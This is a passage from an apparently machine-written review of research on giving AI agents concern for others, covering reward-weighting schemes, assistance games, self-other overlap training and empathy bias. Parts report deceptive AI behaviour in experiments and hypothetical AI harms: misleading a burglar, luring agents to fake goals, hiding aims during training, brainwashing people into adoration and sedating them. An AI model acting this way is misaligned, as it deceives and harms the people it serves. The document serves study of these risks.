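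In the other test, a robot and a simulated human collected batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1 point to them, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. They divided the batteries most equally when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human, and at 1 it took many more.

The method assumes that the other agent likes what the robot likes. This is reasonable for falls and collisions, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat will not. Understanding others through simulation usually has this weakness, and here it also affects the agent's motives. Someone who would want to live as long as possible would, by this method, press treatment on a patient who wants to stop. The researchers suggest combining their approach with methods that infer what the other actually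 wants. They also programmed the swap by hand and gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of view.

*EMOTE* (2023) describes a later design that learns to translate another agent's situation into its own terms. In one game, it learned to treat the other agent's food pellets as it treated its own. But in games where the two agents could harm each other, it was worse at avoiding harm than the comparison methods.

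### Aversion to unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a different formula from behavioural economics. For two agents, it is:

utility = own reward − envy × (other's lead) − guilt × (own lead)

Envy and guilt are weights, and guilt applies only when the agent is ahead. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player is certain to cooperate, defecting is worth 5 − 5 × guilt and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates when its guilt weight is above 0.4. If the other player is certain to defect, cooperating is worth 0 or less and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects, whereas an agent with λ above 0.2 would sacrifice itself by cooperating.

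The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Groups in which every agent felt guilt did well, with two members regularly cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many in one place. A single envious agent could preserve the supply by fining the others, although the fines wasted much of what the group gained. The agents that felt guilt were "quite exploitable", because cooperation required the whole group to feel it.

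Envy involves little concern for others, because an agent that only wants equal outcomes can get them by making someone else worse off. In a third game, an agent with fewer apples than its neighbour could press a button that destroyed its neighbour's apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang et al., 2024) addresses exploitation by letting the weight change. Its agent, LASE, gives part of its reward to its partners. It sets each partner's share by comparing how valuable the partner's last action was to LASE with the value it expected, given its prediction of the partner's behaviour. A partner that helps more than expected receives more, and one that does worse than expected receives nothing. LASE stops giving to partners that constantly exploit it. In the repeated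 Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93. In Cleanup, LASE shared more with a partner that always cleaned than with one that never did.

This protects the agent, but it makes concern depend on usefulness. A patient too ill to do anything for anyone would receive no share. Exploitation is a good reason to stop giving someone resources but not necessarily to stop caring what happens to them, and an agent with a single weight cannot separate the two.

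### Keeping the other's options open

An agent may also have to help another agent whose goals it does not know. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed that the helper should preserve the other agent's range of choices, because having more options helps with most goals. Their simplest measure counts the different situations the other agent could reach within a set number of steps. A second measure also depends on how evenly the probability is spread over those situations.

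In one test, an agent could reach an apple only through a door, which stayed open while a helper stood on a switch. The helper received no reward for the apple and did not know the other agent wanted it. The helper still learned to hold the door open when it looked far enough ahead. In a foraging game, such helpers did about as well as helpers trained directly on the other agent's reward. In a game of tag, they protected the other agent better, possibly because they got feedback at every step from the number of available choices.

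With some settings, the method failed when the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Because a corridor offers few choices, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the other agent from reaching the apple. The helper stopped doing this in the test when it looked further ahead, but Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that preserving choice is not guaranteed to serve someone's actual goals.

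*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. The assistant completes the obvious parts of a task and brings the person to the next point where they need to make a real decision. It finds these points using the model's uncertainty about what comes next.

Giving one person more control can take it away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. Some assistants maximised the user's influence over the future, and others inferred the user's goal and helped achieve it. The study measured how much the bystander's moves affected where it ended up, compared with when the assistant acted at random on the same grid. Across 400 random layouts and four levels of ability, the bystander lost influence in 27 to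 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's ability and objective. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the bystander's influence the same weight as the user's. This raised the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The researchers say there is no ground truth about how to weight the two.

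### Assistance games

All of these designs start with an agent and change how it treats others, whereas an assistance game gives the machine no aims of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The human's preferences determine that reward, and only the human knows them. If the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot's goal should be for the human to have coffee, not for the robot to have it.

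In the formula, the robot has λ = 1 but is unsure what the human's outcome is worth. It therefore has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, and the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences would conclude that she strongly favours paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

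For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts what the human will do and which blocks belong in the house, then searches for a useful next move. A simulated human working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed about 71 per cent of the house. With the assistant, it placed or broke 158 and completed about 80 per cent. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

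Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as an alternative to training on human ratings. Training on ratings can reward deception because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so fooling them doesn't increase it.

That advantage holds only if the machine really has this objective, and an assistance game assumes concern without explaining how to produce it. In Minecraft, the training program had a plan of the finished house and could score every block against it. No program has such a plan of what the mother with kidney failure wants, so a developer would have to use her words, choices or ratings as a substitute, and a machine might learn to influence those. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers more efficient ways to learn in such games, but still starts from a reward that human and machine share.

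The standard game also has only one human. If the mother, her son and her daughter all use the assistant, the definition doesn't specify whose reward it should adopt. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied machines that serve several people and found that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such conflicts. People who share a machine may also have reason to misrepresent what they want.

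Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, argue that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some self-interest balances it. If a good outcome means getting what one wants, two people who each want only what the other wants have nothing to aim for. An assistance game avoids this problem because the human wants something for herself.

### What should count as the other's outcome

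The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other player's outcome as a number in a table, but someone has to decide how to measure a real person's welfare. A machine that maximizes any single measure may do harm.

It could measure pleasure, meaning how good the person feels from moment to moment. An assistant that maximised the mother's pleasure might falsely tell her that her children had made peace. She would feel better, but she would probably be appalled to learn that the assistant had lied.

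Defining welfare as satisfied preferences would rule out some lies, because people generally want the truth about their families. But people often state their wishes badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. An assistant that took the mother's words as literally might cancel all her treatment because of something she said after one bad session.

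Acting on informed preferences would have saved Midas, but nobody can observe what the mother would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. The machine has to guess, and she cannot easily prove it wrong. It might decide that a better-informed version of her would have given up her religion, and then arrange a death that she regards as a sin.

An assistant can avoid guessing what a patient wants by keeping as many of her future choices open as possible. But death would end all of those choices, so the assistant would try to keep her on dialysis even if she had carefully decided to stop.

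The designer still has to make this decision when the machine is uncertain about the human's reward, because the machine learns about the reward from evidence and the designer has to specify what counts as evidence. If the mother smiles at a comforting lie, a machine that takes smiles as evidence of her reward will become more confident that lying to her is right.

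## Proposals for where a machine's concern could come from

A large language model has no weight on another's outcome (λ) that anyone can set by hand, so a developer who wants it to care how people fare needs another way to make it care. Researchers have proposed training a model to process other people as it processes itself, giving a machine needs of its own, and copying the drives that may make humans kind. Some people believe that concern appears by itself in anything that learns, which would make these proposals less urgent.

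### Does concern come free with learning?

A brain gets direct rewards from only a few things, such as food and warmth, but has to evaluate many new situations. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that the brain does this with a learned reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the way the brain represents it. If the brain represents eating chocolate in much the same way whoever eats it, the model will predict some reward when a friend eats chocolate. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and thinks it could also arise in machines with learned reward models, even if their own rewards are purely selfish.

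Suppose a reward model describes situations by two features, "someone is eating chocolate" and "the eater is me", and predicts reward by adding the learned weights of the features that are present. In all its training examples so far, the agent itself eats the chocolate and receives a reward of 1. Standard training that starts both weights at zero raises them equally, to 0.5 each. When a friend eats chocolate, only the first feature is present, so the model predicts a reward of 0.5.

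Then the friend eats the chocolate and no reward follows. Training corrects the error until the first weight is 0 and the second is 1, so the friend's pleasure again has no value. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a comment on Millidge's essay and developed it in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta, because they learn to tell the two apart. Byrnes thinks "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" are even easier to tell apart, since only the first fills my stomach.

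Byrnes accepts that the effect can happen briefly. A baby who likes hugs may enjoy seeing someone else get one, until it learns that it feels nothing when other people are hugged. He also accepts that some overlap lasts, because some of the same brain cells probably represent tofu whoever is eating it. But recognising that Ahmed is eating tofu doesn't give anyone a reason to want him to enjoy it.

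Millidge points out that a brain with separate concepts for "my pain" and "your pain" would need about twice the storage and data. This is a good argument for shared concepts, but the chocolate model also shares a concept, and one extra weight is enough to remove its concern. Millidge also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock. Byrnes can explain this behavior too, since he thinks evolution gave brains a special mechanism that stops them from unlearning concern.

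In the discussion below the essay, Millidge agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and suggested that developers could start from it and train it to be more robust. The two therefore disagree more about how human empathy arose than about what to expect from a powerful machine that nobody has deliberately trained to care.

Concern might also last if other people's welfare kept predicting one's own. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that this could happen in very social animals whose young cannot look after themselves. Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits when their situation changes. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started without a second thought when he was old enough. By the same reasoning, a machine that cared about people because it depended on them might stop caring once it no longer depended on them.

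*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, links shared representations of self and other to conditions that include dependence on others. Mirror neurons, first found in macaque monkeys, fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. Millidge had predicted that artificial networks would develop something similar if they trained alongside other agents. Wyrick trained small networks on "Frog and Toad", a game built to encourage cooperation, in which losing energy stands for distress. Patterns like those of mirror neurons appeared when the network was a suitable size and the game linked the fates of the two characters. A network that is too large can memorise each situation separately, without sharing representations between them.

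Wyrick reports that these patterns supported cooperative behaviour. But the networks learned from examples of correct moves, so the training could have taught them to help. The experiment is evidence for the lasting overlap in meaning that Byrnes already accepts, but it can't show that the overlap would make a network help someone when its own rewards favoured not helping.

### Training a model to process others as itself

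If learning tends to separate self from other, developers could train a model to represent the two more similarly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) do this by increasing self-other overlap, the similarity between a model's internal activity when it processes itself and when it processes someone else. Brain imaging inspired their method. They cite studies in which people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap between self and other in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in their responses to pain.

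The training uses pairs of unfinished prompts. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. A program runs both prompts through the model and records the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer produces. It then calculates a loss, which training tries to reduce:

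loss = (1/n) × Σ (selfᵢ − otherᵢ)²

Here n is the number of activations, and selfᵢ and otherᵢ are the values of the same activation for the two prompts. With only two activations, valued at 0.8 and 0.2 for the model's own case and 0.4 and 0.6 for Bob's, the loss would be (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16. The training prompts do not mention which room holds what, and the loss does not reward honest answers. The hope is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, and so will not mislead Bob if it processes his case like its own.

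In the test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Both want to steal the expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and the researchers count the model's answer as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap one.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
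|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The last column averages five training runs, each tested on 250 versions of the story with rooms and objects that were not in the training prompts. On a general test of conversation, Mistral's score hardly changed and the two larger models lost 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 10. An earlier version of the paper gave Mistral's rates as 95.2 per cent before training and 15.9 per cent after. The starting rate differs greatly between the two versions, which suggests that it depends on details of the test.

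### A change of motive or a change of answer?

A model could answer Bob honestly because it has a new motive, or because it has learned a habit that applies only to similar stories. To test this, Carauleanu and colleagues changed the character's name, the goal and the wording of the question, and the average rate of deception stayed at about 12 per cent or less in all three models. They also wrote two new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room, and the two larger models almost stopped deceiving in both. Mistral, the smallest model, still deceived 99.7 per cent of the time in the treasure hunt and 59.2 per cent in the escape room, so much of its change was specific to the burglar story.

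One sample answer also raises doubts about motive, because its explanation involves a plan to deceive someone. On the researchers' project page, a trained model correctly tells Bob that the espresso machine is in the dining room, but then adds that the plastic fork in the bedroom is "a decoy to mislead others".

The link between overlap and honesty is also uncertain. Gemma's deception fell by 90 percentage points, but the researchers' main measure of overlap did not change. They then looked at a different set of the model's components, where the gap between self and other had shrunk by about 30 per cent. They did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, which might have worked as well. Without that comparison, the results show that the training makes these models more honest in these stories, but they don't show that overlap is the reason.

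Honesty towards Bob, the burglar, is also a strange measure of concern, because someone who cared about the homeowner might well lie to him.

A second experiment shows how overlap can reduce deception without any concern for the other agent. Two simulated agents, blue and red, move around a space with a real goal and a fake one. Red cannot tell which is which, so it follows blue, and blue earns a reward for luring red to the fake goal. The researchers compared blue's activations when red was out of range with its activations when they placed red nearby, then trained blue's network to make the two match while keeping its movements close to what they had been. Blue then behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent whose network responds the same way whether or not anyone is nearby is ignoring the other agent, so it cannot lure red into a trap and also could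 not notice that red needed help.

The case for changing a model's internal activity is that answers are easy to fake. A model could learn to give honest answers during training while keeping a different aim for later. If deception depends on a model separating what it knows from what it leads others to believe, a method that weakens this separation might prevent deception even where nobody is checking. Carauleanu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models deliberately trained to hide their intentions, but they list this as future work. No independent team appears to have published a replication. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which builds on the same idea, calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others.

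Byrnes's objection to empathy by default also matters here. A model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot unlearn the overlap, but companies often keep training their models, and a model could then unlearn it because telling oneself apart from others is useful for almost every task. In the experiment with the blue agent, the overlap persisted despite a reward for deception, but the researchers were still training for overlap at the time and did not report what happened if they stopped.

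### When the other person wants something different

Treating someone as oneself works best when both want the same thing. An assistant that confused itself with a user who wanted coffee would pour itself a cup. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for a similar confusion with a story in which the model and Bob saw the same object in different places. After training, Mistral and Gemma correctly identified where Bob thought the object was every time, and CalmeRys did so 95.2 per cent of the time. The models could still keep track of Bob's separate beliefs, but the researchers did not test whether they could do the same for values that differed from the models' own.

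For a family divided over dialysis, values are the main problem. An assistant learns what "I" would want from its training, which may have favoured secular and individualistic answers. If it processed the son's situation as its own, it might conclude that he would feel relieved once his mother stopped suffering, when he actually fears that she will die in sin. Bussmann and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their golden-rule robot.

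With several people, the loss itself creates a further problem. Let d be the square root of the loss, which behaves like a distance. The distance between two people's representations can never be greater than the sum of their distances from the model's representation of itself:

d(son, daughter) ≤ d(self, son) + d(self, daughter)

If training brings the model's representations of the son and the daughter each to within 0.1 of its representation of itself, those two representations can be at most 0.2 apart. Perfect overlap with both would make them identical at that layer. The model might still represent their disagreement elsewhere, but the training pushes it towards treating everyone as the same person, which is the opposite of the aim of pluralistic alignment.

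A defender could try to limit the overlap to how much an outcome matters, leaving out what the outcome is. The son's fear would then count for the assistant as its own aims do, but it would still be a fear about sin. Carauleanu and colleagues make a similar proposal, to train overlap between the AI's preferences and the user's while preserving the distinctions a task needs. Developers would have to separate "how much this matters" from "what he wants" inside the model, and they have not shown that they can.

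### Giving a machine something to lose

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose basing a machine's concern for others on its own vulnerability. An article from USC Dornsife, the college where co-author Antonio Damasio works, compares AI with sociopaths, who feel little for others but still fear consequences for themselves. An AI system has no pain or fear of death to restrain it.

The proposal draws on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its energy, temperature and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. A machine would have similar conditions to maintain, and harm to others would disturb those conditions. Kingson Man, another co-author, has since helped build a small version. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulates a situation based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh. Only one of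 two agents can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it eats, and it stays low until it gets food. The simulation ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

Each agent has a "drive", which is close to 0 when its energy is high and about 3 when it is low. It receives a reward when its drive falls. A selfish agent with high energy gains nothing by feeding a hungry partner and risks becoming hungry itself, so it should always eat. Yoshida and Man then added part of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

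total drive = own drive + w × partner's drive

With w set to 0.5, feeding a hungry partner lowers the agent's total drive by about 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the risk of going hungry itself raises that drive by about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average. Looking one step ahead, the agent does better by sharing whenever w is above 0.1.

Trained agents without the coupling rarely shared food, even when they could observe their partner's energy directly. Agents with the coupling but no view of their partner's energy passed food often, including when the partner did not need it. Agents with both the coupling and the view learned to share mainly when the partner was hungry. The coupling was also necessary in two larger environments where agents moved around. In one, an injured agent could not move and depended on its partner for food.

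These results fit the earlier evidence that understanding alone does not produce concern, but they don't support vulnerability as its source. The agents that refused to share were just as vulnerable as the ones that shared. The difference was w, which the researchers set by hand and which is equivalent to a λ of one third. Agents with no bodily needs also cooperate once someone gives them a high enough λ.

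Vulnerability may still help a machine to understand others. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man hid the partner's energy from the agent and showed it only an "expression", five numbers that depended on that energy. The agent learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, which an agent with no internal states could not have done, and then applied the same method to its partner. Coupled agents could learn to share in this way.

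But both agents used the same rule to turn energy into expressions, whereas people express their feelings in different ways. The daughter may cry easily, while the son has learned to grieve in silence, and a machine that read both faces by its own rule would badly underestimate his grief. It would also have nothing to compare with his fear for his mother's soul, because running low on energy is a reasonable model for hunger or exhaustion but a poor one for breaking faith with God.

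A machine with needs may also put its own needs ahead of people's. If both agents are hungry and there is one portion of food, eating lowers the coupled agent's total drive by about 3 and sharing lowers it by 1.5, so it eats. Designers could raise w, the weight the machine gives to others' needs, until it put people ahead of itself. But then people's protection would depend on the designers' choice of w, and the machine's own needs would only weaken that protection.

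Work so far consists of simple simulations and some designs, including one by the roboticist Minoru Asada that models pain in a robot. The claim that vulnerability would make a powerful system safe is still only an argument. There is also a moral concern, because a machine that really felt its needs might suffer. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to halt research on conscious machines until 2050 to prevent such suffering. It also reports a suggestion that a conscious system could limit its suffering through states similar to those in Buddhist meditation. Whether a machine must feel anything to show concern is a separate dispute.

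### Sympathy and approval

If, as Byrnes argues, human concern depends on a special mechanism, engineers might copy it. He has been trying to identify the mechanism since before his exchange with Millidge, and in 2024 he published a sketch of a brain circuit that could produce this concern. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the circuit's effects into several kinds of reward. Sympathy reward is the pleasure a person feels when a friend seems happy, and the displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. Approval reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person, which makes people want others to like and admire them. Two further rewards reverse these for enemies, and Byrnes would leave them out of a machine.

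This theory explains why learning does not remove concern. In the chocolate example, the model's concern disappeared because the reward it predicted never came. A person with sympathy reward gets a real reward when a friend is pleased. If that reward were worth 0.5, the prediction would be correct and both weights would stay at 0.5. The brain can also issue this reward when the friend is far away. Byrnes compares this to knowing that a large spider is nearby. Closing one's eyes does not remove the fear, because the thought of the spider also triggers the unpleasant signal.

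In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if engineers gave these drives to a powerful AI that learned the way he thinks brains do. Sympathy reward alone would make it want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. It would have no reason to care how they came to feel that way or whether they had agreed. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replacing humanity with whatever material produces the most pleasure. He sees a weaker form of the same tendency in people, and his examples in *Social drives 1* include slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks and the lobotomies doctors once performed. An assistant with only this drive would sedate all three members of the dialysis family.

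Sympathy can also go wrong in less serious ways. According to Byrnes, it can lead people to want for others what they would enjoy themselves, which is the projection problem again. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate, because if an assistant responds to visible distress, the relative who cries hardest will have the most influence on what happens to the mother.

Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops people from forcing happiness on one another, because someone who wants to be well regarded learns to respect other people's wishes, follow shared norms and take pride in being decent. He is unsure whether approval reward would work the same way in a machine far more powerful than the people around it, and argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

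The pessimist notes that Byrnes is honest partly because he pictures getting caught when he is tempted to lie. A superintelligent machine could find lies that nobody would ever discover, so this would not deter it. If it wanted admiration, its most effective plan would be to brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes is willing to disagree with people in public even when he knows they will think less of him, which suggests that he values honesty for itself. The pessimist replies that people who hold unchecked power over others often start to behave badly. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only under conditions that engineers would have to create deliberately.

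He also worries that the wish for pleasure could win slowly, with a machine that respected social norms nudging them year after year towards accepting a life of sedation. The optimist points out that a very strong sympathy reward would override every other motive and a very weak one would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. Nobody knows what that setting is, and the argument does not show that it would keep working as the machine became more powerful.

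To build concern into a machine, Byrnes writes, engineers would need labelled concepts of human emotions inside it, a way to make it use those concepts when it thinks about people, and a link from those thoughts to reward. None of these exists yet, and he calls the overall problem unsolved. To get the labels, engineers could give the machine emotions of its own, or let it watch many videos of people and then search its network for the concepts it had formed. The rewards might come from those videos and from conversations with people who praise its work. His evidence comes from neuroscience, everyday behaviour and his own introspection, with no experiments on machines. He is also describing a hypothetical brain-like AI that differs from today's language models.

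A machine motivated by approval also needs people whose approval matters to it. Byrnes suggests that programmers could choose whom the machine admires, for example with software that recognises particular people in video. He sees a risk that it would learn to seem honest to them before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns the praise. He therefore prefers a machine that dislikes confusion, enjoys understanding things and comes to take pride in sharing the truth. Such a machine might tell the dialysis family the facts plainly, but the son and the daughter agree on most of the facts. A machine that took its idea of decency from the people it admired would behave differently depending on whether the programmers had chosen hospital ethicists or the elders of the son's religion.

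## Whether concern extends equally to all groups

A machine may care about some people and neglect others, as people often do. Much of the psychologist Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016) is about this problem. Bloom criticizes affective empathy, the sharing of another person's feelings. He compares it to a spotlight, which people tend to point at those who are close to them or resemble them. It is also insensitive to numbers, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand sick children than about one. A health minister guided by affective empathy might pay for one famous child's operation and cut a vaccine programme that would have saved hundreds of unknown children.

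### How partial people are

There is good evidence that people feel more empathy for their own group (the in-group) than for others (out-groups), even when the groups are arbitrary. Montalan, Lelard and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain*, put participants into two artificial groups and showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. This grouping alone biased their judgements of pain towards the in-group.

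*Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched a needle prick people's faces or a cotton swab touch them. Activity rose in two regions that also respond to one's own pain when the needle pricked an in-group face, but one of those regions showed no increase when it pricked an out-group face.

Politics also has a large effect on concern. Across the four studies in *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, people felt more concern for someone on their own political side, with a correlation of 0.44 between group and concern. The bias was stronger among liberals (0.52) than among conservatives (0.36).

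The evidence on single victims is weaker. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reviews it, starting with a well-known experiment in which people gave more to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, than to a famine described in statistics. A later meta-analysis of 41 results found that a single identified victim had an average advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.10), and that identified groups had almost none. A large replication using hypothetical donations found no effect.

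### Can people widen their empathy?

One reply to Bloom is that people partly control their empathy, so they could learn to extend it. In *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, researchers encouraged some participants to believe that empathy is unlimited. Of these, 86 per cent hugged an in-group member and 86 per cent hugged an out-group member, compared with 84 and 70 per cent in the control group.

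Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025), in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, tested in five studies of 4,776 people whether short messages could change empathy. Participants read a few sentences saying, for example, that empathy is unlimited or that it is limited. In the first study, Black and white Americans then read about a poor man of the other race and rated their empathy on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.47 after the "unlimited" message, 5.50 after an unrelated text about investments and 5.07 after the "limited" message. Across the five studies, the messages generally did not raise empathy or donations, but the "limited" message often lowered empathy.

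Practice may work better than a few sentences. Tagesson and colleagues describe a course of three one-hour sessions that made students better at recognising other people's positive emotions eight weeks later but did not increase their empathy for out-groups.

### Compassion guided by reasoning

Bloom proposes "rational compassion", which keeps empathic concern, the wish to help, and uses reasoning to decide whom to help and how. A person can count lives, compare costs and plan ahead without feeling anyone's pain. Some evidence supports separating concern from feeling others' pain. In the research that Raiyan reviews, people's extra generosity towards a single victim came mainly from their own distress, and much less from concern.

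But the political studies measured concern itself and found a large bias, so removing shared feeling would not make people impartial. Reasoning can also lead people to treat others more equally by making them help less. In a follow-up to the Rokia experiment, participants who did arithmetic before donating gave less to Rokia and no more to the famine's other victims.

Bloom's proposal may suit machines better than people, because nobody can decide to care equally about everyone, but a designer can give every person's outcome the same weight (λ) in a simple agent's decisions. Equal weights would still not help someone whose suffering the agent failed to notice.

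### How sympathy fails

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes five ways a person's sympathy for someone who is suffering can fail or weaken. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer at all. He may be thinking about the sufferer without seeing him as a person, for instance because he is looking at a deformity and not the face. He may see the sufferer as an enemy, in which case the pain starts to feel good to the observer. He may see the sufferer as unimportant, which weakens sympathy without removing it. Or he may wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine.

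Sympathy also gives people a reason to let these failures happen. Suppose that watching a friend suffer lowers my reward by 5 units, and that ending his suffering would lower it by 2. Helping is better than watching, but looking away is better than both because it doesn't lower my reward at all. If I cannot look away, I can persuade myself that he deserves it or is exaggerating. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention, and that love and other social drives play a part.

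If a machine's reward depended on the suffering it perceived, as in Byrnes's sketch of a machine with human-like sympathy, it would have the same incentive people have to avoid noticing it. Rewarding the machine for how people actually fare would remove that incentive, but its designers would need a measure of welfare that the machine could not improve by ignoring people.

A language model with fixed weights receives no reward during a conversation, so it gains nothing by ignoring a distressed user. But if raters penalized clumsy replies to distressed people more than refusals during training, the model would learn to refuse. It could also learn the other failures from text in which some groups rarely appear, or appear mainly as stereotypes or enemies.

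### The claim that AI is less biased

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Bloom, fellow psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Daryl Cameron, and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, argues that ChatGPT's expressions of empathy lack several human biases. The paper reports that ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different ethnic, racial and religious groups. It also reports that ChatGPT did not unfairly favour a person for whom it had expressed empathy, and cited norms of fairness as the reason.

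Their evidence is weak. They entered prompts based on classic psychology experiments into one chatbot and described its answers, but reported no sample size or measured difference between groups. A chatbot that talks about fairness may also act unfairly when nobody has raised the subject. The four authors see a possible drawback even if the claim is true, since people may feel most cared for when someone treats them as uniquely important.

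### Replies to people in distress

Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, ran a larger test using 878 Reddit posts from people seeking mental health support. GPT-4 guessed each writer's race from the post and, separately, wrote replies. Other programs scored the replies for empathy. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4's replies scored 2 to 15 per cent lower for apparently Black writers, and 5 to 17 per cent lower for apparently Asian writers, than for writers who seemed white or whose race was unclear. Replies from other Reddit users scored about 11 per cent lower for apparently Black writers than for apparently white ones.

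These writers also described different problems, so race may not explain the gap. To check, the researchers took 11 posts that gave no clue about race and added phrases such as "I am a 32yo Black woman". GPT-4's replies then scored about 0.50 on average for the Black versions and 0.51 for the white ones. This suggests that much of the original gap came from what people wrote about or how they wrote it, although 11 posts are too few to rule out a small effect of race. Even so, a group is worse off if the way its members describe their troubles draws colder replies.

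A study of newer models also found no gap by origin. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to play a doctor delivering a diagnosis, using 156 descriptions of patients. The same two models then rated each speech from 1 to 3 on how far it shared the patient's feelings. Ratings were similar for European, African and Asian patients, and for men and women. They were nearly a point higher for patients with Alzheimer's disease than for those with chronic heart disease, and lower for patients with a medical degree than for those who had only finished high school. The two models' ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation below 0.5, so the study could have missed a modest gap between groups.

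In the most recent test, reported in *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined what models' replies assumed about people. They collected 1,307 posts, most of them by people with suicidal thoughts. They added a sentence such as "I'm Black", "I'm Christian" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of each post and left the rest unchanged. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, answered every version.

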